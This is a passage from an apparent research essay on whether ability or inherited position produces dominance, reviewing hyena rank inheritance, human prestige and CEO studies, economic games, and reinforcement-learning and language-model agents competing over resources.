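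In *The legacy of privilege* (2026), Mosna, Courtiol and colleagues tracked the effects of rank among hyenas in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater over 29 years and eight generations. High-ranking females eat first, start breeding earlier, lose fewer cubs and live longer, and their daughters inherit these advantages. About 19% of females produced half of all offspring, but only 6% accounted for half of the great-grandoffspring. In each of the eight clans, the female with the most living descendants had held the top rank at some point. In one clan, all 52 living hyenas born there were descended from one such female.

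High-ranking mothers would leave more descendants even if their daughters inherited none of their advantages, so Mosna and colleagues measured how much inheritance added. They created shuffled family trees by assigning each hyena a random mother from the females in its clan that had recently bred. The share of female-line ancestors born to a top-ranking mother grew by 15% with each generation back in the shuffled trees and by 32% in the real one.

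The advantage that matters here is social position. Position may well lead to strength, since a cub that eats first has a better chance of growing up big. A biologist who measured only the adults could easily conclude that the big ones had gained their rank by fighting.

### Do cleverer animals rank higher?

Greater intelligence and power sometimes lead to dominance among animals. *Group social rank is associated with performance on a spatial learning task* cites experiments in which dominant starlings, meadow voles and mountain chickadees did better than subordinates on learning or memory tasks. Most of this work used pairs or small groups. By contrast, it also cites research on long-tailed macaques in which subordinates made fewer mistakes on complex problems. Low-ranking chicks were similarly better at transitive inference.

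The closest thing to an overall tally, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Social Dominance Status* and behaviour, covers only male laboratory mice. It lists eight comparisons of dominant and subordinate mice on cognitive tests. Five found no significant difference, and four of those came from one study. Dominant mice scored higher in one comparison and lower in two, though one of the two differences was negligible. The reviewers considered the data too inconsistent to combine. All but one of the comparisons had ten or fewer mice per group, so they could easily have missed a moderate link.

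Where intelligence and rank are linked, rank could be the cause. *Exploring individual variation in associative learning abilities through an operant conditioning task*, a paper on wild baboons, points out that dominant animals may get better food while growing up, and can take their time over a puzzle because others are unlikely to displace them. Low rank might also improve cognition. Subordinate baboons run ahead to reach food before a dominant one arrives, which takes some planning.

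Intelligence could still help an animal rise in rank. According to *The relationship between social rank and spatial learning in pheasants, Phasianus colchicus*, self-control may help an animal avoid pointless fights, and it can learn which rivals to avoid by watching others fight. But knowing which rivals to avoid may protect an animal from injury without raising its rank.

To find out whether intelligence or rank comes first, researchers need to test animals before they meet. *Boldness Predicts Social Status in Zebrafish (Danio rerio)* did this and found that the fish's earlier behaviour predicted which member of each pair would become dominant, but it tested boldness rather than intelligence. On present evidence, the link between intelligence and rank within a species is weak and inconsistent, and there is no good reason to assume that it exists mainly because intelligence raises rank.

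### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

In their Scientific American article, Zador and LeCun say that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, that female orangutans don't seek dominance, and that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

The elephant example is reasonable if it is limited to Asian females. Chase and Lindquist include elephants among the animals whose hierarchies combine dominance with alliances, but they don't distinguish between species. Among African savanna elephants, older females generally outrank younger ones. The difference between the species supports Zador and LeCun, because the one with the larger brain seems to have the weaker hierarchy. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* reports that the brains of Asian females are 0.94 kg (about 21%) heavier than those of African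 females, although African elephants have bigger bodies.

However, two species are a small sample, and brain weight is a crude measure of intelligence. Food might also explain the difference. As *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour* describes it for elephants, the socioecological model predicts fairly equal relationships where competition is mainly between groups, and clearer ranks where females compete within their own group.

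The orangutan example is weaker because a solitary animal has few rivals to outrank, which was also its weakness when LeCun used it against Russell. But solitary primates can still show dominance. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* reports that females won an average of 82% of their contests with males in solitary species and 92% in species that live in pairs, but only 18% in species that live in groups.

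Those percentages also count against the testosterone claim, if it means that dominance occurs mainly among males. So does the way hyenas inherit rank: daughters keep their mother's rank, while sons usually lose it when they move to another clan. Spicher and colleagues found no difference between male and female primates in the steepness of their hierarchies, although their measures depended so much on sampling that they might have missed one.

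Testosterone correlates with rank among males in some species. Male elephants periodically enter musth, a state that begins with a surge of male hormones and in which they advertise for mates. Maguire (2021) found that dominant male cichlids had more testosterone than subordinates, especially in stable groups. But when Oliveira, Almada and Canario measured hormones in males of another cichlid species before they met, the levels poorly predicted which fish would later dominate (*Social Modulation of Sex Steroid Concentrations in the Urine*). High testosterone may therefore be partly a result of dominance. To show that dominance correlates more strongly with testosterone than with intelligence, researchers would have to measure both in the same animals, and Zador and LeCun cite no such study.

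### What carries over to agents that did not evolve

Animals are poor evidence about what a machine would want, because natural selection may have given them a desire for rank. The findings about resources apply better to machines, because Brown's reasoning holds for any defender, living or not, that gains more by keeping others away than it uses up in doing so. The Moroccan dogs lost control of the large pile because a dog can't bite and eat at the same time. A program that could run one copy to guard a resource and another to use it would largely avoid that problem, and could benefit from defending things that no animal would.

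Winner and loser effects apply only to agents that change with experience. A robot whose owner wipes its memory after every contest won't become less likely to fight after a loss, although its rival might still learn to avoid it. An agent can inherit high rank without learning or winning anything. A hyena cub can start near the top this way, and so could a program whose owner gave it control of the only charger.

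Animal studies provide the least evidence about very large differences in ability, because nearly all of them compare members of the same species. Within a species, luck, allies and a high-ranking mother can outweigh a modest advantage in ability, but they may matter little when the advantage is very large.

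## Dominance and equality among humans

People can rise in rank by frightening others, as hens do, but they can also rise because others admire them. Henrich and Gil-White propose a theory of this second route in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). People learn many of their skills from one another, so they benefit from finding someone who is very good at something and staying close enough to copy them. The expert has little reason to put up with learners who offer nothing in return, so the learners listen, flatter and do favours. On this theory, deference is roughly what learners give in exchange for the chance to learn. Unlike someone who obeys out of fear, a learner can stop deferring and go elsewhere.

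In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) illustrate the difference with two American businessmen. Henry Ford II, who ran the Ford Motor Company from 1945 to 1980, humiliated his staff and told those who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." Business leaders travel to Nebraska to ask the investor Warren Buffett for advice. But Ford's grandfather had founded the company, and Ford inherited the position that made him frightening, much as a hyena cub inherits its mother's rank. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich make the general point in *Dominance in humans* that institutional power tends to elicit dominance.

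### Fear and respect in the laboratory

Psychologists have disagreed about whether adults can gain influence through intimidation. In some experiments, actors who behaved in a domineering way gained little influence, which suggested that people listen only to those who seem competent and generous. Cheng and colleagues objected that these actors posed no real threat and that some appeared only on video.

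They ran their own experiment with 191 Canadian students in 36 same-sex groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and every member got a $5 bonus if the group's ranking scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another on statements such as "I am afraid of him/her" (dominance) and "I respect and admire him/her" (prestige).

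The researchers measured influence by asking the group members, by asking two assistants who watched recordings, and by checking how close the group's final ranking was to each student's private one. The correlations were as follows, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, according to group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, according to observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
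| Closeness of the final ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much group members liked the student | −0.06 | 0.73 |

If two measures follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, the person who is higher on one is also higher on the other in a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π of pairs. By this formula, the more dominant of two students would seem more influential about 74% of the time, but would have a private ranking closer to the group's only about 55% of the time. Both domineering and respected students seemed to have much more influence than they actually had on the group's answer.

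Dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated, so students who were feared were about as likely to be respected as those who weren't. In a second experiment, people wearing eye-trackers watched clips of the discussions and looked more at students who ranked high on either trait. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* reports that researchers have also found people gaining rank through both dominance and prestige in small-scale traditional societies.

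These students weren't very frightening, though, with an average dominance rating of 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and nobody had to give up anything valuable. Some studies of children come closer to testing competition over resources. Cheng and colleagues describe work by Patricia Hawley in which children aged three to six were as likely to get control of a toy by grabbing or insulting as by making suggestions and offering help. Other research they cite found that threats and physical fitness predicted influence at ages 9 to 13 but not at 14 to 17.

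Adults who are free to choose their leader seldom pick a domineering one. According to *Rebels with a cause?*, they become more willing to do so when the economy is uncertain or their group is competing with another. Competition for scarce resources may therefore help dominant people both by giving them something to fight over and by making others more willing to follow them.

### How much intelligence helps

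Skill earns prestige, so intelligence should help people rise. *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled earlier research and found a correlation of only 0.17 between leaders' intelligence test scores and outcomes such as how effective others thought they were. By the formula above, the more intelligent of two leaders would get the better rating in about 55% of pairs. These figures may understate the link, because most leaders have already come through schools and jobs that select for intelligence.

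The benefit of intelligence also depends on what the group values. Cheng and colleagues remark that an intelligent professor probably has less influence over a recreational football team than its star player. They also mention an Amazonian society in which prestige was associated with hunting ability, generosity and having many allies. The psychologist Dean Simonton proposed in 1985 that a leader far cleverer than the group could even lose influence, partly because the others would struggle to follow the leader's reasoning.

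Sweden has unusually good data on who becomes a chief executive, because the armed forces tested nearly every man at 18 while military service was compulsory. The tests covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and scored him on traits such as initiative, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) matched the results for 1.3 million men to their later careers. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

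Because the tests came first, running a company can't have raised anyone's score. Research on animal intelligence often faces the worry that high rank improves test performance. A privileged upbringing could still have helped people both score well and come to run a company. Earlier research on Swedish twins attributed 66% to 93% of the variation in these traits to genes and surroundings that brothers share.

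The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. Men in the top 4% made up 17% of these chief executives, so they were about four times as likely as the average man to get such a job. The psychologist's score was a better predictor than cognitive ability, and being tall also helped. On a weighted combination of all three, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5%.

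That advantage is real, but it left most of the outcome unexplained. More than 100 times as many men in management had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief but did not run a large company during the seven years. This is partly because there are so few of these jobs. But the traits also explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chiefs received. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" is a little strong, since half of these chiefs fell outside the top 5%.

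Position can make up for lower ability. Chief executives of family firms scored lower than other chief executives, particularly if they belonged to the founding family but hadn't started the business themselves. Motivation must matter too. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his co-authors suspect many of the cleverest people can't imagine doing the job, despite the pay. They didn't measure this, but if they are right, it is slight evidence against the drive claim.

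### Games in which one side starts ahead

Experimenters can assign power at random, independently of talent. Durham and colleagues had 279 people play Hirshleifer's game of producing and fighting. They tested whether the poorer side would gain on the richer, as his paradox of power predicts, and whether people would fight as much as expected of self-interested players.

The results supported the paradox. Players fought nearly as much as the theory predicted. They held back somewhat more when they kept the same partner from round to round, and even more by the sixteenth round, which suggests that some pairs were learning to cooperate. So the poorer side's relative gains came mainly from costly conflict rather than from generosity by the rich.

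Both sides in that game could fight back, whereas *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) examined what happens when one player makes the final decision. In one version of the game, four students shared a pool of $120. An ordinary player could take up to $30 from it but kept only $1 of every $3 taken. The four then split what was left in the pool equally. Each student received $30 if nobody took anything and $10 if everyone took the maximum.

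Some groups had a "boss", who moved last after seeing what the others had done but faced the same $30 limit. Others had a "king", who also moved last and could take everything that remained. If the first three players leave the pool alone, the king gets $30 by doing the same or $40 by taking it all. Taking it all gains him $10 and loses the others $90 between them.

The first three players seem to have expected this. When there was a king, each left on average only about $13 of the $30 they could have taken, significantly less than when all four players moved at once. The kings then took about $48 of the $70 or so that remained. By these averages, a king earned about $22, each of the others about $11, and the whole group about $55 out of a possible $120.

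In another version, each player started with $10 and could contribute to a shared fund, where every dollar became three. The possible payoffs were the same as in the pool game. The averages imply that bosses earned about $21.40 and kings about $21.90, while the other players earned about $19.50 under a boss and $16.40 under a king. Unlimited power to take thus raised the holder's earnings by about 50 cents and lowered each other player's by about $3. With only seven boss groups and 19 king groups, the difference in their contributions could have been due to chance, but the difference in the pool game was clear.

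Kings also behaved very differently in the two versions. On average, they took $18.16 more from the common pool than the most an ordinary player could have kept, but only 63 cents more from the contributed fund. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity, since people are kinder to players who gave money to the fund than to players who took money from the pool, even when the sums are identical. How the strong use their power can therefore depend on who seems to own the resource at the start.

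The experiment shows that power over a resource can produce an unequal outcome without any difference in ability. Each group played only once, so this outcome is not dominance in the strict sense. Researchers have since tried a version of the game on language models.

Influence can also give powerful people a reason to be generous, provided that others want to imitate them. In the contribution game, putting in $1 returns 75 cents to the giver. But if an admired leader's dollar prompts one other player to add a dollar, the leader gets back $1.50. The leader breaks even on average if the chance of being copied is one in three. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) develops formal models in which prestige can foster cooperation along these lines.

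### Societies that hold their leaders down

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm described how members of some societies without a ruler prevent anyone from becoming one. If a hunter in a small foraging group boasts or starts giving orders, the others criticise, mock or ignore him. If he persists, they may move away, throw him out or, in extreme cases, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the group dominates any member who tries to take control.

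On his account, people in these egalitarian groups would often like to be on top, but they want even more to avoid having someone above them. Cheng and colleagues, citing Boehm, say that even the most egalitarian foragers have differences in rank, which their norms only partly suppress.

Acting together makes it possible to stop a bully. Suppose that stopping him is worth 2 to each of 20 adults, and that the danger of confronting him comes to 10. Anyone who did it alone would end up 8 worse off. If all 20 do it together and share the danger equally, each bears 0.5 and comes out 1.5 ahead. Ridicule and disobedience are useful partly because they carry so little danger that a few people can start without waiting for the rest.

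The mere possibility of resistance can lead people to share more fairly. In a laboratory bargaining game, people who proposed how to divide some money offered fairer splits when the recipients could more easily reject an offer together. They adjusted their offers as soon as they learned that rejection was possible.

Weapons also help the weak. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* describes a dispute in Corsica in the 1850s, in which a small man threatened a larger one with a rock and then a knife. The larger man disarmed him both times. The small man then borrowed a rifle, came back and shot him dead. This is roughly why Hobbes called people equal: even the weakest can kill the strongest.

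In *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (2022), Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki challenge the common assumption that humans lived in small, mobile, egalitarian bands until they took up farming. They argue that the foragers anthropologists have studied are a poor guide to the past, because farmers and states had already taken much of the best land. Earlier foragers could live in richer places, and some probably had large, settled and unequal societies. The peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast of America had hereditary nobles and slaves, even though they lived by fishing and gathering rather than farming.

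Groups evidently managed to restrain their leaders in some places and failed in others, and the resources people lived on seem to explain much of the difference. This makes it risky to treat successful restraint as the natural human condition, though it doesn't show that Boehm was wrong about how groups restrain their leaders.

### Salmon, herds and land

Every society has clever and dull people, so differences in talent can't easily explain why some societies are far more unequal than others. Differences in what people live on explain this better. A large animal provides more meat than a hunter's family can eat before it rots, so he loses little by sharing it. Salmon swim up the same rivers every year, and people can dry the catch and keep it for months. A good fishing spot is therefore worth defending, for the reasons Brown gave about birds, and the stored fish can be used to feed supporters.

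Storage turns small differences in talent into large differences in wealth. Suppose one family produces 12 units of food a year, another produces 10, and each needs 9. If food rots, the first family eats a little more. If food can be stored, the first family saves 3 units a year and the second saves 1, so producing 20% more food lets the first family save three times as much.

Some kinds of wealth also grow by themselves. Suppose two equally skilled herding families start with 30 animals and 10 animals. Each herd grows by 10% a year, and each family eats one animal a year. The smaller herd stays at 10, while the larger reaches about 62 after ten years and about 227 after 25. Drought and disease would make real herds less predictable, but the gap in this example comes entirely from the starting herds.

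Inheritance then carries the gap into the next generation. *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (2009), by Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues, measured how reliably parents passed on three kinds of wealth: bodily strength and skill, social ties, and material goods such as land and livestock. Material goods passed on most reliably, since a child can inherit cattle regardless of ability but may not inherit a parent's skill at hunting. These goods mattered most to herders and to farmers with permanent fields, whose societies had high inequality. Inequality was much lower among foragers and people who grew crops in small plots by hand.

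Since the hand cultivators were about as equal as the foragers, farming alone can't be the cause. Archaeological evidence supports this. *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler et al., 2025) uses differences in house size to estimate inequality across the archaeological record. Lasting inequality usually appeared long after people began to grow crops. It came with farming in which land had replaced labour as the limit on how much people could produce. Inequality was also greatest in settlements at or near the top of a regional hierarchy of towns and villages.

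A shortage of land can let landowners keep part of what other people produce. Suppose a family can produce 10 sacks of grain a year. While free land is nearby, no landowner can get the family to work for less than 10 sacks, because it can leave and farm for itself. Once others own all the good land, its next best option might be worth 4 sacks. The landowner can then offer 5 and keep the other 5, although the family works just as hard and as well as before. Moving away from an overbearing leader, one of the methods Boehm described, also stops working when there is nowhere to go.

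House size is an imperfect measure of wealth and dominance, since a large house may hold a large family and a rich household doesn't necessarily give its neighbours orders. The evidence that scarce land led to inequality is better than the evidence that it led to dominance. The evidence also doesn't show who ends up rich. Talent may well decide which families get ahead early on, and the property they accumulate then keeps their descendants ahead, whether or not those descendants are talented.

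### Gaps wider than any between people

One objection to all this evidence is that people are too much alike to show what would happen if one party had a far larger advantage. Even the most intelligent person has to sleep, can be in only one place at a time and can be overpowered by twenty others. The weak have kept the strong in check by joining together, arming themselves, refusing to cooperate or leaving. These methods work only if the strong are vulnerable or need something from the weak, and a party with a large enough advantage might not be vulnerable or need anything from them.

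The objection has some experimental support. *Parity Promotes Peace* describes a model and an experiment in which two rivals can agree to settle a dispute at random instead of fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and a fight does damage worth 3 to each side. Evenly matched rivals expect 2 from fighting and 5 from a coin toss, so both prefer the coin toss. If one side would win 90% of fights, it expects 6 from fighting and refuses the toss. People in the experiment behaved largely as the model predicted, so a wider gap in strength removed the stronger side's reason to avoid fighting.

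A coin weighted toward the stronger side could restore that reason. If the stronger side had a 90% chance of winning the toss, it would expect 9 and the weaker side 1, and both would do better than by fighting. But this arrangement favors the stronger side, and it works only while fighting still does that side some damage.

People differ far more in wealth and authority than in test scores, so the human evidence does cover wide gaps in position. The kings in the experiment could take everything from the other players, who could take nothing back. Gaps between whole societies have sometimes been wider still, and some encounters between such societies ended in conquest.

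The gap between parents and infants is also very wide, in both intelligence and power. Parents decide nearly everything, yet they give the child much of what they have. So a wide gap doesn't determine how the weaker side fares when the stronger side cares about the weaker one. But parents' concern for their children evolved through natural selection, and a machine would have to get it some other way.

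The finding that property matters more than talent is the least likely to carry over to machines. Human talent doesn't build up over generations the way a herd does, because most of a person's skill dies with them and their children have to start learning again. A computer program's skills are data, which its owner can store, guard and pass on in full to as many copies as the hardware will run, so a program's talent would behave much more like cattle or land.

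## Experiments with agents trained by trial and error

An agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning has neither the evolved instincts of people and animals nor whatever language models absorb from human writing. It starts by acting more or less at random, and its behaviour changes only in response to the rewards it collects. If such agents come to attack their rivals or give way to them, the cause must lie in the rewards, the surroundings or the learning process. They are therefore a fairly clean test of the incentive claim, that control is useful even to an agent with no desire for it.

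### Apples and wolves

Much of this research goes back to two small video games that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In one of them, Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth one point and reappears after a set delay. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

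The researchers trained agents for 40 million steps under different settings and measured how often they fired. Agents became more aggressive when apples took longer to reappear and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. When apples reappeared very quickly, a single agent couldn't have picked them all, so it had nothing to gain from removing its rival.

Leibo and colleagues treat the size of an agent's neural network as a rough measure of its cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks fired more, and according to the researchers' employer, DeepMind (2017), they did so however scarce the apples were. On its own, this result might suggest that greater intelligence makes agents more aggressive.

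The second game, Wolfpack, had the opposite result. Two wolves chase a prey animal, and when one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward. The reward is larger if both are there. Agents with larger networks hunted together more often.

Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour was harder to learn in each game. In the first, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and in the second, hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. A larger network made the harder behaviour easier to learn in both games, but that behaviour was aggression in the first and teamwork in the second.

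By contrast, agents that gave more weight to future rewards cooperated less in both games. In Gathering this is probably because removing a rival takes time now and yields extra apples only later.

These results measure how aggressive the agents became, not whether a larger network beats a smaller one. Aggression also didn't always produce dominance. When both agents in Gathering were aggressive, neither learned to give way. They typically took turns knocking each other out, and each got some time alone with the apples.

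### Guarding a resource that can collapse

Apples in Gathering always grow back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) instead gave 12 agents a common-pool resource, a shared stock of apples that renews itself but collapses if too much is taken. At each step, a picked apple had a 10% chance of growing back if more than four others were close by, but only a 1% chance if there were one or two. If the agents picked every apple in a patch, none grew back there until the next game.

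For roughly the first 900 games, the agents got better at finding apples, but then they became so good at it that they stripped the map of apples. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples per game as they had when moving at random. The harvest recovered only after they learned to use a beam that removed a rival for 25 steps, because this left fewer agents picking at any one time.

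Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to just one of the 12 agents. That agent learned to hold a small territory, keep the others out and leave enough apples for the patch to regrow. It collected more than the rest, which depleted most of the map. Here an advantage in power clearly led to control of a resource, but the advantage was extreme, since the other 11 agents had no means of fighting back.

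When all 12 agents had the beam, the walls made a large difference. Inequality was greater on maps where each region had a single entrance, which made it easier to keep others out. With more entrances or no walls, the agent that did best early on did not keep its lead. Its lead was also temporary when each region had one entrance but all the regions were equally rich. The lead lasted on a map where one region grew apples faster than the others, presumably because the early leader had secured the best land.

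Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam, whatever the others did. But the group collected the most when about seven of the 12 agents didn't use it. The agents therefore had an incentive to fight even though fighting left the group worse off.

### Ranks among identical agents

Rachum and colleagues, whose 300 groups of six identical learners formed stable hierarchies, had the agents play Chicken in random pairs. In each round, the payoffs to the agent on the left are:

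| | Rival presses | Rival yields |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −10 | 5 |
| Yield | −2 | 0 |

Yielding to a rival that always presses loses 2 points, but pressing back loses 10. An agent can therefore learn to yield without being weak or timid. Against a rival that always yields, the agent does better to press, which earns 5 points. If the rival presses with probability *p*, pressing earns an average of 5 − 15*p* points and yielding earns an average of −2*p*, so pressing is better only if *p* is below 5/13, or about 38%.

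These payoffs can turn a chance difference in behavior into a rank. Suppose agents A and B are identical, but A happens to have been pressing in 45% of their meetings and B in 35%. B does better by yielding to an opponent that presses as often as A, so it learns to yield more. A still gains by pressing, because B presses less often, so A learns to press more. Each change reinforces the other until A nearly always presses and B nearly always yields, even though neither had a built-in advantage. The winner and loser effects in animals work in a similar way.

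In a fully settled ranking without ties, the top agent earns 5 points a round, the bottom agent loses 2, and each step up in rank adds 1.4 points.

Only 17 of the 248 different hierarchies contained circles of dominance. If a separate coin toss had decided each pair's relationship, nearly all of the hierarchies would have contained circles, so the relationships within a group must have influenced one another. One likely reason is that each agent used a single neural network for all its rivals, so learning to press against one rival made it more ready to press against the next.

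The agents' only information was a number identifying their opponent. The more often the researchers replaced this number with a random one, the weaker the dominance relationships became, with the two agents in a pair pressing at more similar rates. This makes sense because an agent in the middle of a ranking has to press against some rivals and yield to others, which it can't do if it can't tell them apart.

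Ranks could also outlast the agents that first held them. Rachum and colleagues moved some experienced agents into new groups, where untrained agents took the identifying numbers of the missing members. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers typically reproduced about 80% of the old relationships among their four positions, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The experienced agents kept pressing against any agent with a number they had dominated before, so a newcomer with one of those numbers lost 10 points whenever it pressed back. Some of the experienced agents yielded to a newcomer with a high-ranking number, and that newcomer presumably kept pressing when it met other newcomers. Like a young hyena, it got its rank from the position it was given, not from its ability.

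### Agents that start unequal

All the agents in these groups learned at the same rate. The payoffs suggest that a faster learner could end up at the bottom.

Suppose two agents both start by pressing half the time. Pressing then loses 2.5 points on average and yielding loses only 1, so both begin to yield more. The faster learner might be pressing 35% of the time when the slower one is still at 45%. This puts the faster learner in B's position and the slower one in A's, so the faster learner ends up yielding. This is a calculation about very simple learners, not an experimental result, but it shows how adapting quickly could be a disadvantage.

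*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which adaptable agents were open to exploitation. The agents played 100 consecutive rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers trained an agent against many fixed strategies, so that it learned to work out its opponent's strategy and adjust during the game. They then froze its network and trained a second agent against it.

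The second agent learned to extort the first, steering it into cooperating while taking the larger share of the reward. It had an advantage because it could keep learning from one game to the next and its partner couldn't. When the researchers trained two extorting agents against each other, their attempts to steer each other pushed both towards cooperation, and the relationship was no longer unequal.

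But equality alone didn't produce cooperation. Agents that trained only against each other, rather than against a variety of opponents, ended up defecting. Agents also defected when Weis and colleagues told them which kind of opponent they were facing. Knowing the opponent made ranks possible in Chicken, but here it removed the need to adapt during the game, and with it the pressure that had led to cooperation.

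Physical advantages have simpler effects. In *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives*, Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025) trained simulated fish of different sizes to find food, and let the larger ones swim faster. The larger fish ate more, and bit smaller fish more often than smaller fish bit them. A larger fish also tended to swim straight into a food patch and displace a smaller fish already there, whereas fish of equal size often shared the patch.

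This is weaker evidence that size determined rank than it seems, because the researchers partly built the link into the experiment. They made the penalty for a bite smaller when the victim was the larger fish. They also trained 20 separate populations and chose one for close study partly because its larger fish ate more. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the link between size and food as a confirmation rather than an independent discovery.

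Spreading the same amount of food over more patches made the amounts the fish ate less unequal, although the fish were just as unequal in size. When the fish lost the long-range sense that told them where the others were and how large they were, they bit each other more, but the total amount eaten stayed about the same. Being able to recognise a stronger rival seems to have prevented some fights, as models of animal conflict predict.

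Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, tested several kinds of inequality. One of their games had ten agents and was much like Perolat and colleagues' shared orchard. When five of the agents got 1.5 points per apple and the other five got 0.5, the agents that got less attacked more. Halving the value of every apple halves both what an agent gains by attacking and what it gives up, so an ideal planner would attack just as often as before. The difference probably came from how the agents learned. In another version, five agents had a wider beam and used it more effectively.

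In one game for two agents, an extra power backfired, and the agent that had it ended up with less. Each agent had coins of its own colour. Either could collect any coin for one point, but an agent lost two points whenever the other took one of its coins. When the agent with the extra power took a rival's coin, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. Both agents took whatever coins they could, so the rival spent those steps taking that agent's coins.

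Demir and colleagues also tested a possible remedy: rewarding agents for earning equal amounts. Under one such scheme, low-earning agents singled out high-earning ones for attack because this narrowed the gap. Comparing each agent's earnings with its own usual range, rather than with other agents' earnings, removed this incentive.

These results are averages for each type of agent and don't show who yielded to whom, so they are evidence about power and resources more than about dominance in the strict sense. They show that an advantage can help an agent, make no lasting difference or even harm it, depending on the rules and on what its rivals learn.

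An advantage at the start may also fade over generations. Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, simulated agents that differed in inborn capability, which they passed on to their offspring with random changes. These agents followed fixed rules instead of learning from rewards, and one rule made more capable agents more likely to lead, so the simulation can't show whether capability leads to leadership. In the simulation, early differences in capability affected how a hierarchy first formed more than whether it lasted. Stable hierarchies needed large random changes in each generation, which kept creating new differences.

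### No exit and no bargaining

The hierarchy in Rachum and colleagues' game is stable partly because agents can't refuse to play. If they could leave and earn zero elsewhere, the bottom agent, which loses 2 points a round, would go. The agent above it would then be at the bottom, yielding to everyone who remained, so it would go too. This would continue until the top agent had nobody left to dominate. To keep the others in the game, the top agent would have to press less often.

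The agents can't make deals either. If two of them took turns pressing, each would earn 1.5 points a round on average. The subordinate would much prefer this to losing 2, but the dominant agent already earns 5 and would agree only if it feared losing its position. An agent that sees only its opponent's number also can't tell whose turn it is. Perolat and colleagues note that their agents can't negotiate, build a consensus or appeal to officials either, as people who share fisheries and pastures often do.

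Designers also decide what counts as success and what weapons exist. Leibo and colleagues gave no points for hitting a rival, so their agents weren't simply doing what the designers had rewarded. But the researchers did give the agents a beam to hit rivals with. Without it, the agents would have had to compete by picking faster.

The worlds are small too. The standard networks in Gathering had two layers of 32 units, and the agents chose among eight actions, such as stepping forward, turning and firing. An agent with a larger network still could not build a fence, recruit an ally or invent a longer beam. Skill helps only as far as the eight actions allow, so these games can't show what a very large lead in intelligence would do in a world where the leader can add new moves.

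## Experiments with groups of language models

Agents trained from scratch must discover by trial and error that driving a rival away can benefit them. A language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about kings, markets and quarrels over money, so it can read the rules of a contest and start playing at once. It can also bargain with its rivals and mislead them. In 2026 several researchers put groups of language models into contests over limited resources. In one experiment some agents were larger than others, in another one agent had the right to take last, and in a third one agent had a grander job title. These advantages had very different effects.

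### Paying to think

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a small simulated economy of five language models. Each model starts with a stock of energy and loses some for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. Each simulated day, the models recommend actions to one another, and then each attempts a job, gives energy away or does nothing. The jobs are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty. Models that solve the same question split the reward. A model that runs out of energy stops, and only a donation can restart it.

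Three of the models had about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The other two had 8 and 9 billion. Each time a model ran, it used up

0.015 × *T* × √*S*

units of energy, where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters. A token therefore cost the largest model 1.5 times as much as it cost a small one.

In the competitive version, Hansen and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own energy. The three small models lasted all 30 rounds in each of the five runs. The 8-billion-parameter model lasted 14.0 rounds on average, and the 9-billion-parameter model lasted 5.2.

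The higher price explains only part of this. The largest model spent about 451 units a round, while the small ones spent 104 to 140, so it must also have generated more than twice as many tokens as they did. To cover 451 units with medium questions alone, it would have needed to answer 90% of them correctly and never share a reward. In a later version with cheaper tokens, it answered 56% of its medium questions and 34% of its hard ones correctly.

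That later version charged every model the same price per token, and all five survived. The larger two were still the least efficient, earning 1.7 and 1.5 units for each unit they spent, while the small models earned between 2.1 and 2.8. But the change also lowered the price for every model, by half for the small models and by two-thirds for the largest. The larger two would probably not have survived if prices had only been made equal. If all five had paid the small models' original price and behaved the same way, the larger two would have earned only about 0.9 and 0.75 units for each unit spent, and would still have been running down their reserves.

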